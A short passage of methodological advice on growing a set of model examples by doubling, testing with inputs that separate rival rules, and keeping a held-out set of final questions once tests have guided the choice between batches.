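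Doubling the number of examples each time works better than adding one at a time, because a single example rarely changes the results by more than chance would. If going from 20 to 40 changes nothing, the developer can reasonably stop, provided that the tests include inputs on which the rival rules disagree. Without such inputs, steady results can be misleading, as when forty exchanges about wine are tested only with questions about wine. A developer who has used the tests to choose between batches has made those tests part of the specification, so the final check needs questions that played no part in those choices.
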